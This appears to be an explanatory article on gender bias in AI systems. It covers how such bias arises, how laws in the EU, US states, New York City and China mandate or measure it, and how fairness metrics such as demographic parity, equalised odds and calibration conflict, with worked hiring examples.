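# Gender bias in AI systems: what can be mandated and what can be measured

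## What counts as gender bias in an AI system?

Gender bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic difference in how the system treats, describes or serves people according to their gender. The difference can disadvantage women or men, but it isn't necessarily unfair. For example, a medical tool may be right to apply different haemoglobin ranges to women and men. Gender bias can occur in systems that make or help make decisions about people, such as those that rank job applicants, price loans or choose who sees an advertisement. It can also occur in general-purpose systems, such as image generators and the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots, which are trained on huge amounts of text to write answers to requests.

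Governments, courts and buyers increasingly require AI systems to be free of gender bias or to be tested for it. A binding requirement of this kind is a mandate, whether it comes from a law, a regulator, a court order or a government contract. Whoever writes a mandate has to define "bias", and some of the available definitions contradict each other.

### Sex, gender and what a test records

The World Health Organization's *Gender and health* (2021) treats sex as biological attributes such as chromosomes, hormones and anatomy, and gender as the norms, roles and relations that a society attaches to women and men. Gender identity is a person's inner experience of gender, which may differ from the sex they were assigned at birth. The Council of Europe's *Sex and gender* notes that people often use the words "sex" and "gender" interchangeably in everyday speech, and that some languages have no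 separate word for gender.

Discrimination laws mostly use the word "sex", but tests of AI systems usually record neither sex nor gender identity. They record a cue, such as a first name, a pronoun or the look of a face, and the tester infers sex or gender from it. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) use "gender" in their first experiment to mean the category that a chatbot assigns to an imaginary writer from stereotyped hints, and they make no claim about biological sex. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) recorded only whether the person in a generated picture looked like a man, because a synthetic person has no gender identity.

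Most tests also allow only two genders. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019) reviewed 150 language-processing papers that mention gender and found that only 5.6% explicitly allowed for non-binary people. Even researchers who object to a binary definition tend to use one in their tests. For example, *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025) defines gender as social and non-binary but tests only two categories for lack of data.

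### Unequal decisions, unequal quality, stereotyped output

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on algorithmic harm. Terminology varied widely, but the field largely agreed on three labels.

Allocative harm is a matter of unequal decisions. A hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, say, and fewer of them get interviews.

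Quality-of-service harm means a system works worse for some people than for others. In 2022 the UK Home Office tested the software police use to compare a suspect's face with custody photographs, and it produced false matches more often for women than for men, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The harm can also depend on gender and race together. False matches were particularly high for Black women in later tests, as Eastern Eye reported in *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

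Representational harm covers stereotyped or demeaning output. *How AI Fails Women* (Gender Equity Policy Institute, 2026) reports that LLMs mostly produce men when asked for an "intelligent" person and mostly women when asked for a "beautiful" one.

The labels matter to anyone drafting a mandate because they describe different injuries. A woman whom a hiring tool ranks too low has suffered a definite loss, and in principle someone can identify her. Stereotyped pictures have no such victim. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) explains that they affect what people believe about a group, and so the group's standing in society. A rule about hiring decisions will not cover these pictures.

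### How bias gets in

The best-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned, which Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters described in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), relying on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team built models to rate applicants from one to five stars. There were eventually 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. They learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges.

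Engineers edited the programs to neutralise those terms, but this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't produce the same result in other ways. The models also gave more weight to verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Gender bias was probably not the only reason the project ended, since Dastin's sources also said the tool recommended unqualified people for all manner of jobs, almost at random. The article is good evidence of how a hiring model can learn gender bias, but it doesn't show how large the effect was, because it gives no figure for how many points a woman's résumé lost.

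Gender bias starts with past data. A hiring model that looks for people who resemble earlier applicants will tend to reproduce the existing workforce, a result that the ACLU's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* calls "virtually guaranteed". Records can also contain too little data on women. *Gender Bias in AI Systems* (Ayata, 2026) reviews work on medical tools that may miss a heart attack when a woman's symptoms differ from the male pattern, because their data come mainly from male patients.

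Bias can also come from the choice of target, the outcome a model is trained to predict. Databases don't record who is a good employee, so developers use an outcome that is recorded, such as who was hired, who was promoted or who stayed five years. If managers promoted men more readily than equally good women, a model that predicts promotion perfectly will reproduce that preference, and checking its accuracy against the same records won't reveal the bias.

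Deleting the gender column doesn't remove the bias, because other facts act as proxies for gender. The verbs in Amazon's case were proxies, and so are career gaps, since women stop work to look after children more often than men do.

After learning from text, LLMs go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers that scored well. The raters' tastes and the company's instructions to them can shape how the model handles gender. Bolzoni and Capraro describe a 2024 study in which three OpenAI models attributed stereotypically masculine sentences to female writers far more often than they attributed feminine sentences to male writers. The researchers attributed this to the feedback stage rather than the original training text. That seems plausible, since ordinary writing is unlikely to teach a model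 to associate Superman action figures with girls more than boys, but the researchers inferred it from the finished models' answers.

Bias can also depend on whom a tool is used to assess. Courts use risk scores in sentencing and release decisions, and developers built and tested some of these scores mainly on men. The Gender Equity Policy Institute notes that in validation studies of two such tools, police rearrested women less often than men with the same score. The scores were about right for men but overstated the danger from women, and nobody would have noticed this error if courts had used the scores only for men.

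### One hiring rule, two kinds of discrimination

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment, called direct discrimination in Europe, means treating someone differently because of gender. Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in Europe, occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one gender without sufficient justification.

Suppose a hiring tool rejects every applicant whose résumé shows a gap of more than a year. If 100 women and 100 men apply, and 30 of the women and 10 of the men have such a gap, 70 women and 90 men pass. The tool doesn't use gender, so this is a natural case of disparate impact, and the argument will be about whether the employer can justify the rule by showing that people with gaps do the job worse.

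Suppose an email turns up in which the personnel manager says she chose the rule to keep out young mothers. The rejected women then also have a case of disparate treatment, because gender was the reason for the rule. The code, the 70 and the 90 are all unchanged, so nobody could have learned that reason from the tool's output. Nor can anyone tell from the output whether the rule was justified.

The employer might respond by adding points to every woman's score until the gap closes. But gender then enters the decision, and a man who loses his place can complain of disparate treatment.

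### The model and the product around it

People rarely use a model on its own. A deployed model comes with company-written instructions that users never see, filters that block some requests or answers, settings, and software that may reword a request before it reaches the model. Any of these can change how gender appears in the output.

A single word in the prompt can change how often an image generator draws men. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) ran six openly available image generators on their own machines. When they asked for a "beautiful" portrait of a surgeon, FLUX.1-dev drew a man in 5% of pictures, compared with 67% when they asked for a "corporate" one. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that the commercial generator Midjourney drew men in 82.1% of pictures when the prompt named an occupation and 65.7% when it described the role instead. A company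 that adds an adjective to its customers' requests without telling them could shift the result by more than most mandates would tolerate, and a tester with access to the model alone would miss it. Vandewiele and colleagues excluded commercial products because their added prompts and settings are hidden and can change without notice.

Bolzoni and Capraro instead tested nine of their ten models through the ordinary consumer website or app. In one experiment, they asked each model 50 times whether it is acceptable to abuse a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, and 50 times whether it is acceptable to abuse a man. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 for the woman and 6.10 for the man. Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on a model from the same GPT-5 family, answered 1 every time for both. Microsoft doesn't disclose the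 exact version, so the underlying models may also differ. Still, an auditor could not have relied on tests of one product to certify the other.

### What should a picture of a nurse show?

Even with perfect measurements, people would disagree about what the result should be, because they use "unbiased" in at least three senses: the system ignores gender, it produces equal results for women and men, or it reflects the world accurately. For a hiring tool, these mean roughly that a score stays the same when only the applicant's gender changes, that women and men pass at the same rate, and that scores match applicants' ability to do the job. The conflict is easier to see with an image generator, for example when users ask it for a nurse a hundred times and never mention gender.

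If ignoring gender means that nobody adjusts anything, a request for a hundred pictures of nurses may well produce a hundred women. Vandewiele and colleagues tested six models with five wordings of the prompt, sorted 500 nurse pictures per model by hand, and found no men. Software can give a different count. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) used a face-analysis program and reports 40% men among the nurses from Stable Diffusion XL, one of the same six models. Its prompts and image sizes were different, but either wording matters far more than the five versions suggest or the program misread a lot of faces. Defenders of this standard can say that nobody has adjusted the results to favor one gender. But the training pictures already had gender in them, so leaving the model alone preserves whatever pattern they contained.

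Under a standard of equal results, 100 pictures of nurses would show 50 women and 50 men. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) treats a one-to-one ratio as the unbiased outcome for every profession. It therefore counts its nurse pictures as biased, because 91.5% of them showed women. Anyone can check whether a set of pictures meets this standard, and a boy who looks at pictures that do will see that men can be nurses. But those pictures would misrepresent real hospitals, where most nurses are women.

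An accuracy standard would require the pictures to match the actual workforce. About 87% of registered nurses in the United States are women, according to USAFacts' *How many nurses are there in the US?*, so an accurate set of 100 pictures would show about 87 women and 13 men. The 91.5% share of women is 4.5 percentage points from that standard and 41.5 points from the one-to-one standard. An exact 50/50 split would be 37 points from the accuracy standard.

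Accuracy is a difficult standard too, because the correct figure depends on the country and on how an occupation is defined. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared image generators with Finnish job statistics, and acknowledges that some occupations would fall into a different group elsewhere. Gupta and Brown had to choose a true figure for "cleaner", which in American data is about 29% women if the word means janitors and 89% if it means maids and housekeepers. They used a weighted average of 46%. A single picture also can't reflect a percentage. If 87% of nurses are women, a generator that draws the most likely nurse every time will draw only women.

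The choice of standard can reverse the direction of the measured bias. For jobs that women dominate, men appeared in 22.5% of the pictures from the 13 image generators that Contreras tested. That share is far too low against a 50% standard, but slightly too high against the 17.0% of those jobs that men actually hold, according to the American labour data Contreras collected.

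## What do laws and government rules require?

Mandates on gender bias differ mainly in what they require. Some ban discrimination. Others prescribe a procedure, such as checking training data, or make companies publish test results. A few set a figure that a system must reach. One American rule requires the language models that government agencies buy to be "neutral".

A company can comply with one of these laws and break another. Suppose an AI hiring tool passes 70 of 100 women and 90 of 100 men, as the career-gap rule did. New York City's bias-audit law would require the employer to publish figures showing the gap, but would let it keep using the tool however large the gap was. An employer in Illinois wouldn't have to publish anything, but a woman the tool rejected could bring a discrimination claim.

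### Bans on discrimination

Most countries forbid employers from discriminating by sex, whether a manager or a program makes the decision. Several recent rules explicitly apply this ban to AI.

Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. Because the law covers effects, a claimant doesn't need to prove that anyone intended to discriminate against women. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for such decisions. They don't have to test it for bias, and the law doesn't specify how large a gap between groups must be to be unlawful.

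California's Civil Rights Council, a state regulator, has similar rules. Since 1 October 2025, employers may not use an automated system that discriminates on a protected ground, and they must keep data from their automated systems for four years. Testing is voluntary here too, but when an employer defends itself in court, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant, as is the employer's response to the results. If an employer finds a disparity and does nothing, that can be used as evidence against it.

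China's ban on discrimination covers chatbots and image generators as well as tools that make decisions. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. These companies must take effective measures against discrimination, including gender discrimination, when they design algorithms, choose training data and run the service. A chatbot's stereotyped story about a nurse could therefore be a compliance problem. The same article of the Measures also requires output to uphold "core socialist values".

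Older equality law can also apply to an AI system without amendment. The campaign group Global Witness placed job adverts on Facebook without targeting either sex. In France, women made up 93% of the audience for the preschool teacher adverts and 6% for the mechanic adverts. As Napolitano recounts in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026), the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminatory in February 2025, and France's equality regulator agreed that October. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling. It had argued that its system looks for the people most interested in an advert, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. European equality law sets no percentage at which an audience becomes too male or too female, so the dispute was about whether interest justifies the gap.

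### What the EU AI Act asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly prescribes procedures, as did the law Colorado passed the same year. The EU act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are standalone systems, such as software for hiring, credit, education and welfare. Others are part of a product that already has its own EU safety law, such as a medical device or a lift. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. The deployer, the organisation that uses it, has fewer.

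*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended text of Article 10 of the EU AI Act. Providers must examine the data they use to train and test a system for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used.

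These duties would have required Amazon's engineers to notice that most of their résumés came from men, consider whether this could lead to discrimination, and act on the answer. Article 10 also covers a provider's assumptions about what its data measure. A company that trains a model to predict promotion assumes that promotion measures merit, and an inspector could question that. The article specifically mentions feedback loops, in which a system's output shapes its later input. A hiring tool creates one if the people it recommends this year become next year's training data.

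Article 10 is about data, though, and a system can treat women and men differently even when its data look fine. Article 9 comes closer to regulating results. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must test it against the provider's own predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. Neither article names a metric for bias or gives a number, so nobody could tell from the 70 and the 90 alone whether the hiring tool complies. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) calls this gap critical because researchers have several competing definitions of fairness.

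Providers must give employers who buy a system instructions that state, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Under Article 27, certain deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights themselves. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire to help them do this.

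Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as a recruiter's tool built on a language model, but not an ordinary chatbot that uses the same model to write stories about nurses. Providers of general-purpose models have separate documentation duties, which include describing any methods they use to detect bias in training data. A new Article 4a also lets companies use sensitive personal data to look for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it doesn't require them to do so.

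### The start date and the exemption for older systems

None of the duties for high-risk AI systems applies yet. Providers of stand-alone systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the EU published an amending law on 24 July, as reported in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). These providers now have until 2 December 2027, and providers of systems in products have until 2 August 2028.

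The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two reasons for the delay. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. Companies would have faced a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected.

The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the start date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could stay on sale for years with no Article 10 examination. Much will depend on whether regulators treat retraining a model on new data as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those meant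 for private employers have no such deadline. Discrimination law applies to all these systems in the meantime.

### Who checks

Providers will check most stand-alone systems themselves, including those used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. Article 43 prescribes this procedure, called "internal control", for these four areas. The provider must sign a declaration that its system complies and keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years.

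The exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, whose providers may assess themselves only if they have applied the EU's official technical standards in full. Otherwise a notified body, an outside organisation with government approval to check products, must assess the system. If the police will use the system, a public authority does this instead. The Commission can later extend outside checks to the other stand-alone systems, after considering how well self-assessment has worked.

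A provider can conclude that its system isn't high-risk even though it belongs to a listed field. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

Providers that assess their own systems still face legal risk. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies. Equality bodies, the public agencies that handle discrimination complaints, can also obtain a provider's documentation through the authority that supervises the market, but they have to know which system to ask about. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, has published a guide to these powers, *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025).

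### The draft standard on bias

The Act relies on technical standards to turn its general duties into specific instructions. *Standardised bias?* notes that Article 10 sets out principles and leaves much of the technical detail to Europe's standards bodies. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the duties it covers. Providers may prove compliance in other ways, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains, and they remain responsible for meeting the law itself. Most companies will probably still follow the standards to avoid having to argue their case with a regulator.

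The standard for bias is prEN 18283, which opened for public comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano, the draft would require a provider to first identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex. For each risk, the provider would have to choose a metric and justify the choice. It would then have to decide how much error it will tolerate before it runs any tests. It would record all of this in a "bias profile" that forms part of the system's technical documentation.

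The choice of metric can decide the result. Napolitano imagines a tool that screens two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in one group and 20 in the other. Suppose the first group is men and the second is women, and the tool recommends 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else. It recommends 40 men and 16 women. The gap is zero if the provider chooses to compare the share of qualified people recommended, but 24 percentage points if it compares the share of all applicants recommended. Both choices have respectable defenders, and the draft acknowledges that a system can't do its best on every metric at once.

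Fixing the tolerance in advance stops a provider from measuring a gap of 12 points and then deciding that 15 is acceptable, but the provider can still choose 15 at the start. Although the authorities could challenge its reasons, they would have no official number to compare the tolerance with.

The draft also puts the burden of proof on the provider, because a system is acceptable only once tests have shown that it is. This matters most when a test is small. Suppose the provider tolerates a gap of 10 points and tries the tool on 50 women and 50 men, and the tool passes 28 women (56%) and 30 men (60%). A conventional statistical test would not find this 4-point gap significant. But with so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 15 points in favour of women to 23 points in favour of men, so the provider hasn't shown that it is below 10. If the provider tested 1,000 women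 and 1,000 men and found the same percentages, the plausible range would shrink to roughly 0 to 8 points, and the tool would be acceptable. Under the conventional approach, a provider can improve its chances of passing by testing fewer people.

Testing is compulsory for the data and the system's output, but only recommended for real-world outcomes. For example, the provider of a hiring tool would have to check whom the tool recommends, but not whom employers hire.

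The scope of the draft is less clear. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for the project, says the document includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from Europe's trade union confederation, describes the scope more narrowly, as bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. On that reading, a company that deliberately built its system to show job adverts to the people most likely to click might argue that the resulting gender gap lies outside the standard, though discrimination law would still apply.

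Providers may not have the final bias standard until about October 2027, some two months before stand-alone systems must comply. This estimate assumes that comments close in January 2027 and that the remaining steps take as long as they did for the first AI Act standard, on quality management. Comments on that standard closed in January 2026, and ETUC counted 1,288 of them. The standard then failed its initial vote, but the Commission still cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October.

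### Should providers choose the metric?

Napolitano's main objection is that the people an AI system assesses won't see the choices behind it. The AI Act and EU data protection law give them some rights to an explanation of an automated decision, but no right to know in advance which metric the provider chose and why, what biases it found or how large a gap it would accept. The bias profile goes only to the authorities. A woman rejected because of a badly chosen threshold may never suspect it, nor will anyone else unless somebody investigates. The Facebook cases started with a campaign group, and a well-known European case on credit scoring started with one person who challenged a refusal.

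The process of writing the standard is also fairly closed. Private organisations write the drafts, which are confidential while in progress. A non-governmental organisation complained about this, and the European Ombudsman, the EU's official watchdog, decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press for more transparent procedures.

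There is a good case against writing one metric into law. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* makes this case about accuracy, which the Act also requires without giving a number. It argues that measuring performance involves value judgements that depend on context, and that the coming standard on accuracy is unlikely to settle them. Measuring bias involves such judgements too. Suppose a hospital tool flags likely heart attacks, and 10 in 100 male patients and 5 in 100 female patients are having one. A law requiring the tool to flag equal shares of women and men would make it either miss sick men or raise false alarms about healthy women. A more sensible test for this tool is whether it misses sick women more often than sick men. It makes more sense to require equal shares when showing people job adverts, because the point is to let them know that a job exists.

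A fixed numerical limit has similar problems. A gap of 5 points might be tolerable in a tool that suggests training courses but not in one that decides who gets a loan. Europe's standards bodies seem to have accepted this for AI risk in general. A draft on AI risk management, released for comment by the British standards body BSI, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels.

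This supports using different metrics for different tools, but it doesn't show that the company selling a tool should choose the metric, or that applicants shouldn't be told which one was chosen. A regulator could set a metric for each type of use, such as one for hiring and another for diagnosis. Or the law could let providers choose but require them to publish their choice, which would give researchers and claimants something to test. The EU has done neither, so a lot depends on authorities that were behind schedule in 2026.

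### Publishing a figure or reaching one

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on publicity instead. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check them for bias each year and must publish a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For the 70 women and 90 men, it is 70/90, or 0.78. That is slightly below the 0.80 that American regulators have long used as a rule of thumb for spotting possible disparate impact, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

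Few mandates set a number. The clearest example is Meta's 2022 settlement of a lawsuit with the US Department of Justice, which required the company to bring the audiences that saw housing adverts on its platforms closer to the audiences eligible to see them, by agreed amounts. Those amounts applied only to Meta and to one kind of system.

China has something like a general pass mark. Its cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements for generative AI in 2024, and a national standard succeeded them in November 2025. Under the 2024 requirements, companies had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including gender discrimination, and at least 90% of a model's sampled answers had to be acceptable. But the 90% applied to all the risks together, and only 50 questions had to cover gender discrimination. If 50 of 2,000 questions concerned gender,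 a chatbot that failed all 50 and passed the rest would score 97.5%.

### "Unbiased" in American government contracts

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the LLMs that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

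*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies how to apply the order. This memo, M-26-04, by White House budget director Russell Vought, covers every LLM that an agency buys, except those in national security systems and those under a free, open-source licence. Since 11 December 2025, agencies have had to put the two principles into new contracts for LLMs. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add the principles to older contracts, at the latest before extending them.

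Vendors must at least provide their acceptable use rules, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. Agencies can also ask about the model's hidden instructions, its content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. They can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Vought sets no metric or threshold, and his example of a bias test compares answers to paired prompts on political topics. Agencies have more discretion over whether to apply the principles to image generators and other AI models.

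The order addresses gender as part of its objection to ideology. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, and objects to manipulating how models represent race and sex. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes, when users asked for pictures. A user who asks for a picture of a medieval pope and gets a woman has reason to complain, and hidden instructions are hard for the public to detect or challenge.

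A step that removes bias under one rule can count as bias under the order. Suppose a vendor secretly instructs a chatbot to make half the surgeons in its stories women. By the standard of equal results, the vendor has corrected a stereotype, but under the order it may have built a hidden ideological judgement into the output. In China, the same instruction might count as an effective measure against gender discrimination. The vendor could reduce the conflict by telling users about the instruction, because the order makes an exception for judgements that users can readily see.

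The order doesn't clearly favour leaving a model unadjusted, either. If an image generator never drew male nurses and its developer raised their share to the American figure of 13%, the developer would be adjusting how the model represents the sexes, but also making it more accurate. The two principles seem to conflict here, and Vought's memo doesn't explain which takes priority.

The conflict with European law is limited, because Article 10 mostly concerns systems that make decisions about people, whereas the order concerns LLMs that the US government buys. But a company may sell the same model to a European recruiter and a US agency. The agency may ask the vendor to disclose any changes made to comply with another government's rules, including Article 10 or California law. It doesn't have to reject a model because of such changes. The memo expires on 11 December 2027, nine days after the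 EU's duties for stand-alone systems begin, unless the budget office extends it. The executive order has no expiry date.

### The rules side by side

| Rule and status | Demand | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendment (since 1 January 2026) | Employers must not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and must tell workers they use it | None | None |
| California employment regulations (since 1 October 2025) | Employers must not use automated systems that discriminate, and must keep data for four years | None; testing counts as evidence | None |
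| China's Interim Measures on generative AI (since 15 August 2023) | Companies must take effective measures against gender and other discrimination | None in the measures; share of acceptable answers in the 2024 technical requirements | None in the measures; 90% across all risks in the 2024 requirements |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 10 (from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for products) | Providers must examine data for bias, mitigate it and test the system | Provider chooses | Provider sets it before testing |
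| prEN 18283 (draft, voluntary) | Providers identify groups at risk, justify a metric and file a bias profile | Provider chooses for each risk | Provider sets it before testing |
| New York City Local Law 144 (in force) | Employers must obtain a yearly bias audit and publish a summary | Impact ratio | None |
| Meta's settlement with the US Department of Justice (2022) | Meta must narrow the gap between eligible and actual audiences for housing adverts | Difference between the two audiences | Agreed figures |
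| Executive Order 14319 and M-26-04 (in force; memo expires 11 December 2027 unless extended) | Agencies must buy LLMs that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral | None | None |

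## Which numbers show that a decision system treats women and men differently?

Most of the rules above leave the choice of metric to others. The main metrics for a system that makes decisions about people all compare a rate for women with the same rate for men. They differ in whether they count everyone who applied, only qualified people, or only the people the system selected.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of the men and 300 of the women are qualified, so the base rates are 50% and 30%. In each group, a screening tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants (its true positive rate) and 10% of the unqualified applicants (its false positive rate).

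| | Qualified, selected | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, selected | Unqualified, rejected | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 400 | 100 | 50 | 450 | 450 |
| 1,000 women | 240 | 60 | 70 | 630 | 310 |

### What each measure counts

The selection rate is the number selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often, here the men:

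impact ratio = (310 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (450 ÷ 1,000) = 0.31 ÷ 0.45 = 0.69

The other measures each require some rate to be the same for women and men.

| Criterion | Rate that must be equal | Women | Men | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | selected ÷ all applicants | 31% | 45% | Fails |
| Equal opportunity | qualified people selected ÷ all qualified people | 80% | 80% | Holds |
| Equalised odds | the rate above, and also unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% | Holds |
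| Predictive parity | qualified people selected ÷ all people selected (precision) | 77% | 89% | Fails |
| Calibration | qualified people with a given score ÷ all people with that score, for every score | 77% of selected, 9% of rejected | 89% of selected, 18% of rejected | Fails |

So the same tool is fair to women by two of these criteria and unfair by three.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity, and argues that demographic parity has two serious faults. First, an employer can satisfy it by choosing men carefully and women carelessly. If the employer picked 450 women at random, about 135 of them would be qualified, compared with 400 of the 450 men, yet the impact ratio would be a perfect 1.00. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect tool. A tool that selected every qualified person and nobody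 else would take 500 men and 300 women, for an impact ratio of 0.60. The flawed tool has a higher ratio, 0.69, because it mistakenly selects more unqualified women than unqualified men.

A perfectly accurate tool satisfies equalised odds. The criterion also gives employers a reason to collect better data, because an employer whose tool is poor at recognising qualified women has to improve it for women or accept less accurate results for men.

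Predictive parity and calibration matter most to whoever uses the result. A manager who learns that 89% of the selected men are qualified, but only 77% of the selected women, has a reason to trust the tool less when it recommends a woman. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives this as a reason to want calibration. Its definition is a little stricter than the one in the table. For example, of the people who receive a score of 0.7, 70% of the women and 70% of the men must be qualified. A tool that only outputs yes or no in effect gives two scores, so the table also checks the rejected applicants.

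The court risk scores that overstated the danger from women were miscalibrated. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) mentions another case, a risk tool for supervising people after a federal conviction in the United States. Early studies suggested that a given score indicated the same risk across races but different risks for women and men.

An auditor can calculate all of these measures from counts like those in the first table without knowing how the tool works, which helps when the tool is a trade secret. But Hardt and colleagues also proved that situations which call for different judgements about fairness can produce identical counts. For example, the career-gap rule gave the same figures whether or not the manager meant to keep out young mothers.

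### What it would take to select 45% of the women

To reach demographic parity without rejecting any more men, the employer would have to select another 140 women. The tool rejected only 60 qualified women, so at least 80 of the extra women would be unqualified. At best, the employer would select all 300 qualified women and 150 unqualified ones. Women's precision would then drop from 77% to 67%, and their false positive rate would rise to 21%, about twice the men's.

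The best case assumes that someone can pick out the 60 qualified women the tool missed. If the employer instead chose the 140 at random from the rejected women, only about 12 would be qualified, and precision would drop to 56%. Lowering the cut-off score for women would probably give a result between the two.

Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on what the candidates are selected for. If they are selected for a half-hour interview, the employer wastes some afternoons but may find 60 good candidates it would have missed. Nobody should accept the same trade-off when deciding who may fly an airliner. The employer could also equalise the rates by selecting 140 fewer men, which would bring the impact ratio to 1.00 without helping any women.

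### Why the measures conflict

A better-designed tool could not have met every criterion in the table either. If a tool selects the same share of qualified people in each group and the same share of unqualified people, it will select a larger share of the group with the higher proportion of qualified members. The conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity is less obvious, and Chouldechova explained it with some short algebra.

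Call the base rate p, the true positive rate TPR, the false positive rate FPR and the precision PPV (for "positive predictive value"). In a group of N people, the tool selects N × p × TPR qualified people and N × (1 − p) × FPR unqualified people. Dividing the second number by the first gives the number of unqualified people selected for each qualified one. By the definition of precision, that number is also (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging them gives:

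FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

For the men in the example, the product is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10. For the women, it is 0.429 × 0.292 × 0.8 = 0.10. The first term depends only on the base rate, which differs between the groups. If both groups have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate, the precision term must therefore differ.

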